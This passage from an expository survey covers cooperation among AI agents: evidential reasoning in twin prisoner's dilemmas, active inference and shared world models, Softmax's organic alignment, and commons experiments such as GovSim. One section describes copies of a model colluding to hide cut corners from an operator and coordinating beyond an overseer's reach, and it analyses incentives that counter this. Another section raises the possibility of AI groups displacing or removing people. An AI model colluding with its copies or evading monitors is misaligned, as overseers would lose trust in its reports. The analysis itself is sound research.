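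The experiment tests continual learning but leaves out most of what makes embedding difficult. The agent had no surroundings apart from its own actions, and the wave it produced served no purpose. The objective also gives the agent no reason to protect anything. An agent that scored well on the objective would, like the water program, need repeated inspection.

### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, make the opposite simplification. Their agents have unlimited computing power, as AIXI does, but each agent includes itself in what it predicts. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including how the agent will act and how everything else will respond.

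AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment only on what it observes, while the new agent also updates on what it does. If it considers cooperating with another machine, it sets aside every universe in which it would have defected at that point. In many of the remaining universes, the other machine runs the same program and cooperates too. The agent's choice is therefore evidence about the other machine's choice, although it doesn't affect that choice.

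Two agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like instances of the same AI model run by one company or animals that share genes. They may also have developed the same strategy separately because they faced similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity by comparing the probability an agent assigns to a combination of its own policy and its surroundings with the probability it would assign if the two were unrelated. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is cooperative by design, and the same chance that the other agent is. If the two were unrelated, the chance that both are cooperative would be 25 per cent. If the agent puts it at 40 per cent, the similarity for that combination is log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.68 bits.

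Self-prediction affects cooperation only if an agent starts out believing that others may resemble it. Without that initial belief, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one that treats itself as separate from the world.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

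Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating yields 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 3p on average. Defecting yields 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, or p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p on average. Cooperating is better when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, that is, when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

| Probability of the same choice (p) | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
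|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an AI system plays against an exact copy of itself. A player that reasons this way cooperates with its copy even if its only goal is to maximize its own points.

### The causal objection

The calculation follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Defenders of the causal theory object that the other player's choice doesn't depend on the agent's. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability x, cooperating yields an average of 3x points and defecting yields 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, which is 1 + x points more whatever x is. A causal theorist would compare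 the evidential player to someone who avoids the doctor because a visit would be a sign of illness, even though staying at home doesn't make them healthier.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that stands outside the system it models and intervenes in it. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world, so its choice is not an intervention from outside. If the agent treats its choice as one, it ignores evidence about its copy, predicts less accurately and scores 1 point instead of 3.

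The causal theorist can answer that the twins who got 3 points were lucky to face opponents who cooperated, and that each would have got 5 by defecting. Critics reply that no exact copy ever gets 5. The two sides disagree about whether an outcome that can't occur should count in the comparison, the same difficulty the $10 bill raised. Under a third approach, functional decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output everywhere it runs. But no one has yet defined mathematically what it means for a fixed procedure to produce an output that it doesn't produce.

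The dispute matters less for designers than for the agents, because a company that installs the same program in both machines causes both choices. Even by causal reasoning, the company should compare the 3 points from mutual cooperation with the 1 point from mutual defection. If it wants the machines to earn points, it should install a program that cooperates with its copies.

### Recognising a copy

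Real agents would rarely have proof that another agent is their copy, so Meulemans and colleagues study two agents that have to find out whether they are copies. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with some belief that the other is identical to it, and otherwise treats the other as a random draw from a pool of policies. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This means cooperating gains 1 point against a copy and loses 1 point against an unrelated player, so it is worthwhile once the agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

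Suppose that one policy in twenty in the pool always defects and the rest choose by coin toss. Two identical agents each start with a 10 per cent belief that the other is a copy. Both defect at first, and each round in which their moves match raises that belief. It reaches 40 per cent after three rounds and just over 50 per cent after four, so both cooperate from the fifth round on. If they start at 4 per cent instead, the belief never rises above 46 per cent, because the other agent could still be an unrelated player that always defects, and so both defect forever.

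Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should start with a high belief that another agent is identical to it, because describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing two different ones. This argument rests on simplicity and may be wrong about the agents that a system actually meets.

### What counts as an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' choices are linked to its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, all players also use the same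 account of how their policies are linked to judge actions that none of them takes. Mutual cooperation between twins can satisfy both definitions.

They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where the payoffs are known and the players see each other's moves. If the agents also start with identical beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

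Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out little in more realistic settings, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. An agent may wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, so it never changes and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such settings, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. Embedding can make the problem worse, because the agent may treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Trying actions at random could correct such beliefs, but it could also permanently disable the agent.

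Agents that model themselves as part of the world also have a smaller advantage over ordinary agents in these settings, because an agent that treats itself as separate can learn to cooperate with its copy if it wrongly believes that its own move causes the copy's move.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

The convergence proofs require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives some initial probability to the universe it lives in. That universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding the correct hypothesis to those the agent considers can therefore change its behaviour and make the hypothesis wrong. With two agents, each correction to one agent's hypotheses can also leave the other without a correct one.

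Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with an imaginary device that returns answers to questions about programs, including programs that use the device themselves. It returns a random answer when a definite one would contradict itself. All the agents have to use the same device, so part of their agreement about one another is built in. They must also give every action a nonzero probability, which avoids dividing by zero when they consider an action they expect not to take.

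No computer can run these agents, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to violate the grain-of-truth condition. They see a resemblance to today's AI models, which predict actions and observations in one sequence, and many of which are copies of a common base model. But companies train those models by adjusting them gradually on batches of data, while the proofs assume exact updating. Researchers don't yet know whether the agents would still cooperate under such approximations. They also don't know how an embedded agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure, which is a problem in robust delegation.

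### Cooperation with people, and collusion between copies

The calculation supports cooperation by AI systems that see themselves as part of the world only when their choices are correlated with those of the other agent. Suppose an AI system believes that a certain person cooperates nine times in ten whatever the system does. Cooperating with that person yields 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The advantage of defecting grows as the person becomes more likely to cooperate. Systems trained on human writing may come to reason somewhat like people, but nothing in the theory guarantees that p, the probability that both make the same choice, would exceed 5/7.

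Prediction could link the inspectors' choices to the system's, which similarity does not do. If inspectors could forecast the system's choice correctly nine times in ten, and always made the choice they forecast, p would be 0.9 and cooperating would have the better expected outcome. They would have to understand the system well enough to forecast choices that it might prefer to hide. If people can also respond afterwards, for example by withdrawing the system's access, even causal reasoning can favour cooperation. Other proposals do not depend on this argument because they rely on shared generative models or on training agents in groups.

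The reasoning that supports cooperation among copies also supports collusion. Suppose an operator has two copies of a model check each other's work, and both have cut corners. Suppose also that staying silent corresponds to cooperating and reporting to defecting, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If p is above 5/7, both stay silent. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that awareness of similarity could let large numbers of AI agents coordinate with very little communication. This is a drawback for an overseer, who may have no messages to intercept.

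The operator could raise the reward for being the only one to report. Reporting is better when that reward exceeds 2p/(1 − p), which is 18 points if p is 0.9 and 198 points if p is 0.99. No such reward is large enough for exact copies, because neither is ever the only one to report. A checker from another developer would probably lower p, although separately trained systems can arrive at the same strategy. A better remedy is to reward reports even when both copies make them. If each gets 4 points when both report, reporting is better at every value of p, provided the operator has correctly judged how much they value silence.

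## Shared models in networks of people and machines

Copies of an AI model can cooperate because they run the same program, but people and machines that have little in common need some other basis. Some researchers in active inference propose giving them a shared model of the world. Active inference is a theory in which agents perceive and act so as to keep their observations close to what their own model predicts. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2022) describes the most ambitious plan, a network of people, robots, vehicles and sensors that pool their information. All its authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that sells software built on active inference.

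### Boundaries and free energy

Active inference starts from the boundary between a thing and its surroundings. Air temperature, for example, affects a person's skin directly and the internal organs only indirectly. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) describes the interaction across this boundary as a loop. External states affect an agent's sensory states, which affect its internal states, and these affect its active states, which act on the outside world. The sensory and active states form the boundary, called a Markov blanket. For a program that allots a river's water, the gauges are sensory, the stored numbers are internal, the allotments are active, and the river and the farms are external.

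Friston and colleagues argue that such a boundary lasts only if the system can predict and control what happens at it. The system therefore acts as if it had a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce observations. They apply this description even to rocks, so it can't by itself tell an engineer what to build. The engineering comes from a quantity called variational free energy, which measures how badly a belief fits an observation. In the form that de Vries (2023), in *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals*, gives, it is

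F = Σ q(z) log [q(z)/p(z)] − Σ q(z) log p(x|z).

Here x is the observation, z stands for its possible hidden causes, p(z) is how probable the agent thought each cause was before the observation, and q(z) is how probable it thinks each is now. The first sum is the complexity, or how far the agent has changed its mind. The second is the accuracy, or how well the new belief explains the observation.

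Suppose a water office gives even odds that this is a drought year, and then its river gauge reads low. The gauge reads low in 80 per cent of drought years and 20 per cent of other years. With natural logarithms, three possible new beliefs score as follows:

| New belief in drought | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 80 per cent | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
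| 100 per cent | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

Ignoring the gauge and trusting it completely give equally bad scores. A belief of 80 per cent gives the lowest score, and it is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The remaining 0.693 is the surprise of the reading itself, which cannot be removed by changing beliefs about this year's weather. An agent can lower its future surprise by improving its model or by acting to make expected observations more likely.

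To choose actions, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy, which is low when a plan is expected to bring a large information gain (a change in the agent's beliefs) and outcomes the agent prefers. The model expresses preferences as probabilities, treating desired outcomes as likely. Suppose the office's program gives "enough water" a preference of 0.9 and "shortage" 0.1, and can either read the gauge or release stored water. Reading the gauge brings an average information gain of 0.193. Releasing water raises the chance of having enough from 50 to 55 per cent, which is worth 0.05 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.110, so the program reads the gauge because its value is higher. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, the release would be worth 0.230 and the program would choose that.

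### Joining agents into larger ones

Friston and colleagues illustrate shared models with the example of six people in a dark room who each touch part of a large animal. One person alone would have to feel their way from tail to trunk, but six people who tell each other what they feel soon agree that it is an elephant. This works only if they all have the concepts of a trunk and a leg, and words for them. They need not share everything, because each person's model can separate what is in the room, which is the same for everyone, from where that person is standing.

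In the proposed network, each agent would hold its own copy of the common parts of the model and exchange messages about them. A message would contain probabilities, so that the receiver knows how certain the sender is, along with the part of the model it concerns and where it came from. Agents would listen to the messages from which they expect to learn most. Because the theory applies the same description at every scale, a group with its own boundary could count as a larger agent made of smaller ones. Friston and colleagues don't want its members to be interchangeable, as ants are, since the network gains from people who know different things. They set out five stages of development:

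| Stage | What the system does | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Optimises a fixed objective, like most AI at the time | Already reached |
| Sentient | Seeks information and preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Takes the perspective of users and other AI systems | 2 years |
| Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other systems | 8 years |

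"Sentient" here means responsive to the senses and does not imply consciousness. The paper equates the third stage with artificial general intelligence and the fifth, roughly, with superintelligence. It rates the theory behind every stage as established, but calls a working demonstration of the fifth "aspirational".

### Pooling evidence about a drought

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to several readings when probabilities are expressed as odds. Each reading multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is in a drought than otherwise. The low river gauge reading has a ratio of 80/20 = 4. Suppose a farmer's soil probe reads dry in 75 per cent of drought years and 25 per cent of others, a ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, the gauge alone gives a drought probability of 80 per cent and the probe alone gives 75 per cent. Together they give odds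 of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent, so the office and the farmer are both better informed if they share their readings.

The multiplication assumes that the two instruments' errors are independent. If both readings pass through one broken data logger that reports dryness whatever the weather, they contain no information, and the probability should stay at 50 per cent instead of rising to 92. Every agent that accepts the pooled belief also takes on the error, and then needs contrary evidence of 12 to 1 to get back to even odds.

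If the office had allowed a 10 per cent chance of such a fault, the same two readings would have put the probability of drought at 82 per cent. More low readings don't necessarily make drought more probable. If ten gauges like the first all read low through that logger, the probability of drought is only 66 per cent. Ten working gauges would all read low in only about one drought in nine, so a broken logger becomes a likely explanation.

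Agents can also become overconfident without a faulty instrument. Suppose the office and the farmer both put the odds at 12 to 1 and get no new readings for a month. If each sends the other its odds and treats the message it receives as new evidence, the odds become 12 × 12 = 144 to 1, a probability of more than 99 per cent. Another exchange makes them 20,736 to 1.

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in simulated agents searching for an object. Two agents that could not move to gather evidence grew steadily more certain of their initial guess. In another run, four agents began convinced that the object was in a certain place. All of them eventually went there and failed to see it, but the other agents' messages outweighed what each had observed.

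Sending only the likelihood of each new observation, without the sender's prior belief, removed both problems. But across all starting positions, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared whole beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. Sharing likelihoods also wouldn't solve the problem of the broken logger, because each receiver would still treat the sender as an independent observer. The receiver would need to know which readings came through the same device.

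### Simulated teams

In an early test of the collective idea, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) simulated two agents moving around a ring of 60 cells looking for food. One had a good sensor and the other a very poor one. Each had a private target, and they also shared one. The researchers varied whether the weaker agent had a "theory of mind", which let it infer its own position from its partner's movements, and whether the agents' private goals were switched on. They ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

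Theory of mind alone helped the weak agent but did not improve the pair's collective score. Removing the private goals improved the collective score, but the weak agent reached its target more slowly than with theory of mind. Combining the two worked best. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that alignment emerged from the agents' own dynamics, although they had set the goal alignment by hand. They also warn that an agent that relies too much on a confident partner may follow it to the wrong place. They present the work as exploratory and compare active inference agents only with one another.

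In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier work for assuming that all agents have the same model. They gave one agent separate representations of its own beliefs and another agent's, so that it could predict what the other would do and plan around it. On a grid of nine cells, two ordinary agents trying to swap corners collided in the middle and got stuck, while the new agent went around the other. In a second task, the new agent looked for another apple when it expected the other agent to take the known one. The researchers compared it only with a pair of agents that lacked this ability. They all work at VERSES, which had given a two-year timeframe for such perspective-taking systems. That period has now passed.

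The strongest multi-agent evidence comes from outside the company. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared belief causes two problems. When robots pool their conclusions by multiplying them, they count their common starting belief once per robot, as the office and the farmer did. When they plan, they all see the same gap in the team's knowledge and go to investigate it.

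A reading that is right nine times in ten gives 0.53 bits of information about a yes-or-no question at even odds. A second such reading adds only 0.21 bits. If two robots ignore each other's plans, each estimates its gain at 0.53 bits, for a total of 1.06, which is more than the one bit the question contains. To avoid counting the same information twice, Wu and colleagues have robots send only what their new data add when pooling information, and choose in turn when planning, with each allowing for what the earlier ones will probably learn.

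In one test, three simulated robots mapped a quantity that varied over a square. The table gives their average error, where lower is better, over 100 runs on invented fields and 100 on a temperature map interpolated from real sensors in a laboratory:

| Method | Invented fields | Temperature map |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| Corrected pooling only | 0.330 | 0.589 |
| Corrected planning only | 0.564 | 0.684 |
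| Both corrections | 0.129 | 0.354 |
| Fixed back-and-forth sweep | 0.310 | 0.357 |
| Separate area for each robot | 0.131 | 0.292 |

Without corrected pooling, the robots' estimated uncertainty about their map fell so low that they stopped exploring. With both corrections, they did very well on the synthetic fields, which were generated from the same family of models that the robots used to learn. But giving each robot its own area worked equally well on those fields. It worked better on the temperature map, because a shared model coordinates a team well only when the model is good, and the team's model fit that map poorly.

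In another test, three simulated rovers looked for valuable rocks. When their starting beliefs were right, correcting pooling alone had no effect on their reward, but correcting both pooling and planning raised it from 31.4 to 34.2. When all the rovers started with the same wrong belief, corrected pooling raised the reward from 26.5 to 30.9.

These results compare ways of planning with a shared model, and none of the baselines was a team trained by reinforcement learning. In the mapping task, the method chose the same plans as an older one that did not use active inference. The proofs assume that no robot's actions affect what another robot observes and that sensor errors are independent, so they do not cover causal embedding or the broken logger.

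### A game with human partners

In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues had 69 participants play an online naming game with a computer agent. Each partner saw only part of the information about an object, and they took turns proposing names for it. The agent accepted a new name with a probability that depended on how well the name fitted its own category for the object. If that category was half as likely under the new name as under the current one, the agent accepted the new name half the time.

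Human–AI pairs sorted the objects more accurately as they played, and the agent's final names reflected both partners' information better than names it learned alone. The researchers also tested an agent that accepted every name and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found no significant difference between the two agents. The experiment therefore supports learning from a partner more clearly than it supports the first agent's rule for accepting names. The game was also cooperative, so neither partner had a reason to mislead the other.

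### Preferences and rewards

Friston and colleagues present active inference as an alternative to maximising reward. They treat reinforcement learning as the special case in which an agent has one precise preference, for reward, and is nearly indifferent to everything else. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) similarly claims that putting preferences inside the generative model removes the need to design rewards separately.

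Someone still has to write the preferences. Wei (2024), who also works at VERSES, shows in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that a designer can turn any reward into a preference by making each observation's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In the water example, preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 are the same as a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, for having enough water. Neither version protects a wetland downstream unless someone includes it.

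*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that active inference and reward maximisation lead to the same actions in the limit where the agent's preferences become infinitely sharp and its inferences are exact. Standard active inference then maximises reward one step ahead, and a version that accounts for the agent's future beliefs when planning does so over any finite number of steps.

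An active inference agent still differs from an ideal reward maximiser in that it values information gain for its own sake. The reward maximiser explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward. Wei proves that the information-gain term partly compensates for a weakness of the standard version, which plans as if it would learn nothing while acting. But the term can also divert the agent from its task, as when the water program read a gauge instead of releasing water.

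Friston and colleagues could answer that preferences should come from what a system needs to keep existing, which would make it embedded in the dependent sense. But in their experiments, Pitliya and colleagues gave their agents a high utility for reaching a target and a severe penalty for leaving the grid, as a reward designer would have.

There is little evidence so far that active inference performs far better than existing methods. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that it often matches classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat the best existing methods on three long household tasks, but this is VERSES' own result and involves a single simulated robot.

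### Safety claims and tests

The clearest safety argument is that explicit models would be easier to audit than today's neural networks. Friston and colleagues expect this because an inspector can query a system's beliefs and how certain each one is. In the drought example, an inspector could find the odds of 12 to 1 and trace them to two readings. Easier auditing is plausible for a model with a few named causes but less certain for a large network that learns its own categories, and none of these experiments tested whether people could find a fault by querying an agent.

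de Vries argues for another property, robustness. If many small units each pass messages whenever they can reduce free energy, the system can carry on after one of them breaks. His paper sets out requirements for a software toolbox and does not report a test of this.

Researchers have tested narrower properties. Wu and colleagues confirmed that corrected pooling gives a team the same belief as one computer holding all the data, and Çatal and colleagues removed two kinds of group error in small simulations. These methods help with honest mistakes. Çatal and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future research, so how to handle a participant who deliberately sends false evidence remains an open problem.

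An agent can use an accurate model of someone to help or to exploit them, depending on its preferences. The broader hope that agents with a shared model will understand people and therefore cooperate with them thus depends on those preferences too. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) criticises earlier work on belief sharing for not analysing strategic behaviour. It claims to prove that agents that minimise their collective free energy come close to a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, since in a single prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection.

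Shared models could even add a risk that AI systems narrow people's tastes. Friston and colleagues write that maximising the evidence for a model amounts, roughly, to "making the world as predictable as possible". They have mutual understanding in mind, but a recommender also makes its viewers more predictable when it narrows their tastes. The agent's drive for information works against this only while it still has something to learn about them.

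Friston and colleagues do not claim to have solved these problems. They mention networks that lose their diversity of views or settle into relations like those of predator and prey. They also accept that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that regulation and social policy will probably have to address some of these problems.

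## Learning a role in a group

The designers of the shared-model teams wrote each agent's preferences by hand. Softmax, a company founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, proposes that agents instead learn a common goal by living together, an approach called organic alignment. The company has published a plan but apparently no results. For almost a decade, other researchers have studied how AI agents share fisheries, orchards and energy stores. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether agents look after a resource they all depend on.

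### From cells to larger agents

*Align to flourish*, Softmax's mission statement, says that individuals are aligned when they share fundamental goals. This alignment becomes organic when the members of a mutually dependent group all adopt the group's flourishing as a goal. Softmax compares such a group to the body, where liver and muscle cells do different daily work but both serve the organism, a new individual with its own goals. The company sees the same process in animal colonies, families, guilds and nations.

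Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and such errors are more likely to matter as the system gets smarter. Control would then work best on weak systems, where people need it least. An organically aligned agent should get better at aligning itself as it becomes more capable. But intelligence also helps an agent exploit its group, so a smarter agent will align itself better only if it has a motive to. In Softmax's account, that motive has to come from the group the agent depends on.

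Softmax plans to start by training several agents at once with reinforcement learning in a simple, game-like world. Once small groups can align, each group should act as a larger and more capable agent. The next level of training then takes place among these larger agents, and this repeats until the systems can align with people. Softmax expects the learning to be hard because each agent is working out its role while the others are changing theirs. It thinks this requires a learning process as general as evolution or culture.

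The mission statement reports no experiments. As of October 2026, Softmax does not appear to have published a test in which an aligned group became a larger agent, or in which such an agent then aligned with others. The claim that organic alignment scales therefore has no published support. Researchers could run such a test in Metta, the company's simulator, which has a scenario where a group that wants to turn everything into paperclips faces a group that defends itself.

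### When dependence gives a reason to cooperate

An agent that depends on its group has a reason to keep the group going, but that reason is weaker when other members bear most of the damage it causes. Suppose five agents produce 100 units together and share them equally. If one secretly takes 10 extra units in a way that reduces the joint output by 30, its share falls from 20 to 14. It ends up 4 units ahead, even though it still gets most of its income from the group.

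If the agents were as specialised as organs, the same theft could stop production altogether, and the thief would then lose its share of 20 units to gain 10. Specialised roles matter to Softmax's argument because they can make a member suffer heavily for harm it does to the others. The loss also has to come soon enough for the agent to take it into account.

Cells also have reason to cooperate because they descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, which most of them can pass on only through the body's eggs or sperm. Copies of one AI model resemble cells in this respect, and agents that recognise their similarity may cooperate for that reason alone. People and AI systems have no such common origin, so a mixed group would have to rely mainly on interdependence.

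### Cancer, parasites and loyal armies

Cancer shows that a part can depend completely on the whole and still harm it. A tumour cannot live without the body, but its cells outgrow their neighbours long before the body dies. A defender of organic alignment can reply that most bodies keep cancer in check for decades, partly because immune cells kill abnormal cells and many damaged cells destroy themselves. This protection depends on detecting and removing harmful cells as well as on a shared goal, and a group of AI agents would need some equivalent.

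A parasite depends on a host that does not need it. AI systems might become parasites by living off human work and giving little back. A well-aligned group of AI systems might also decide that people are the parasites and remove them for the good of the whole. Softmax's definition excludes both cases at the start because it requires mutual dependence, but it does not ensure that the dependence stays mutual.

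Human groups can be loyal and specialised and still cause disasters. An invading army has all the internal features that Softmax describes, and the regimes of Stalin and Mao drew on millions of people who worked for a common cause. Softmax could reply that those regimes were hierarchies held together by command and fear. That is partly true, but many of their members believed in the cause. Softmax could also propose widening the group until it includes everyone it might harm. Under its plan, each group would join a larger one that could restrain it, but the largest group would have no larger one to restrain it.

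AI systems' dependence on people can also fade. Today's systems need people to make chips, generate power and repair machines. If other machines took over this work, the systems would lose that reason to protect people, and in Lo and Zhao's model, selection then stops favouring alignment. Concern for others can outlast the need for them, as when adults care for ageing parents, and the same could be true of AI systems that had learned to care. But caring for people would then bring these systems no material return, and they might face competitors that did not provide such care.

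### A competitor that cares for no one

Suppose two AI groups are equally rich, and each can earn 20 per cent a year on what it owns. One reinvests all its income. The other spends a tenth of its income on people's welfare and so grows by 18 per cent a year. After about 41 years, the first group is twice as rich as the second. If the groups grew at these rates every month instead of every year, this would take less than three and a half years.

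Sceptics of organic alignment think this process would gradually push people aside, even if no AI system wanted to harm them. They doubt a simple rule would help. If every AI group had to support 100,000 people, for example, the groups under the most pressure would look for whatever support met the rule with the fewest resources.

Defenders point to symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into one. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. The merged cells flourished, so cooperation can win a long competition. Sceptics reply that the mitochondrion survived by giving up its independence, and that most people would be horrified to hold a similar position in a larger machine. Competition might also favour AI groups that dropped their human members, if waiting for human decisions slowed them down.

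The agreement to protect the ozone layer provides another argument for cooperation. Countries agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying it before substitutes were ready for large-scale use, and the deadline made companies develop substitutes. Sceptics expect AI to be harder to restrain, because an unrestricted system could be worth far more than a refrigerant, and because hiding such a system may be much easier than detecting it. There may also be no obvious violation to detect, since companies and governments could hand over their decisions to AI one at a time, each for a good local reason.

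Defenders would therefore start with small communities, each with an AI steward that serves only that community, and settle wider conflicts by linking the communities at higher levels. Sceptics doubt that a highly capable steward would keep to such a narrow task. But both sides accept that lasting cooperation needs some way to restrain those who stop contributing. In the invented example, any penalty that cut the selfish group's growth by more than two percentage points would remove its advantage. Researchers can test on a small scale whether AI agents can set up such penalties and use them well.

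### Commons that lasted

A commons is a resource that many can use and that overuse can destroy. Game theory predicts that self-interested users will generally ruin it, an outcome economists call the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that had sustained shared resources for a long time. She found eight features that lasting institutions tended to share and failed ones tended to lack. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on her work to distinguish open access from a governed commons.

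She and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments with people. *AgentCity* (2026) reports that groups unable to communicate achieved 37 per cent of the best possible yield, while groups that could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions on themselves achieved 97 to 100 per cent.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the problem of managing a shared resource. Their agents moved around a simulated orchard and received a reward for each apple they collected. Apples grew back faster where more apples remained nearby, and a patch stripped bare never grew back. Agents could also temporarily remove a rival from play by hitting it with a beam. Each agent learned separately, and none received a reward for preserving the orchard.

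The agents first learned to gather apples quickly, which depleted the patches. Later they learned to zap one another, and the apples lasted longer because fewer agents were picking them at any time. Where the layout let some agents defend a patch, those agents could harvest it sustainably while others went without. Through trial and error, the agents had learned to protect the commons by excluding competitors, which is closer to how territorial animals behave than to how the cells of a body do.

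### The GovSim fishery

Unlike the orchard agents, language models can negotiate. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether negotiation helped. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose a catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each took 12 tons, the stock would be 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch would use up the rest.

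A run survived if the stock lasted 12 months. The researchers also wrote versions with a pasture and a polluted river that followed the same arithmetic. They ran each version five times per model, which gives 15 runs for each row below:

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
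| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 |

Greed explains only part of the failure. When asked to choose a catch on their own, even the best models chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that could work out the sustainable limit while estimating what others would do survived longer in the simulation.

Among the four models that survived most often, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not communicate than when they could. In their conversations, they mostly negotiated and exchanged information, and only about 1 per cent of remarks excused or punished anyone's behaviour.

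Groups also survived four months longer on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. The sentence was based on the moral test "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them could not calculate themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of the moral idea from the effect of knowing the limit.

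The norms were fragile. In one test, four GPT-4o agents spent three months together before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53 to 33 per cent, though in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models. More recent work suggests that some agents don't need to negotiate. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), a prompt made each agent consider who else had the same role and whether they were competing for the same resource. All five then chose 10 tons in the first month, although none had proposed it. One example from one month is too little to estimate a survival rate, and all five agents reasoned in the same way.

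### Norms and imitation

GovSim's agents receive a description of how the lake works. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld the rules that turned effort into income because they worried that a model might otherwise reproduce a strategy from its training text. Their agents had to learn from their own catches and from what happened to others. They could punish a peer at some cost to themselves, imitate richer peers, and vote each round on a group norm that they wrote in ordinary language.

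A run ended when an agent starved, when the fish ran out, or after 50 rounds. In a lake where fish multiplied quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agents usually lasted about 30. In a lake where fish multiplied slowly, groups of larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations. But altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved in the lake where fish multiplied quickly.

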